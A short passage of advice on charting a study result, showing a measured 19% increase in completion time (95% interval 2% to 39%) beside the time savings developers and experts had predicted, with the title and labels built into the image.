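> **Note:** The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer.

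The chart can show the measured 19% increase in completion time next to the time savings that the developers and experts had predicted. Viewers can then see the overestimate, and the title can report the slowdown. The title and labels should be part of the image file, because people often share a chart without the caption from the surrounding page.
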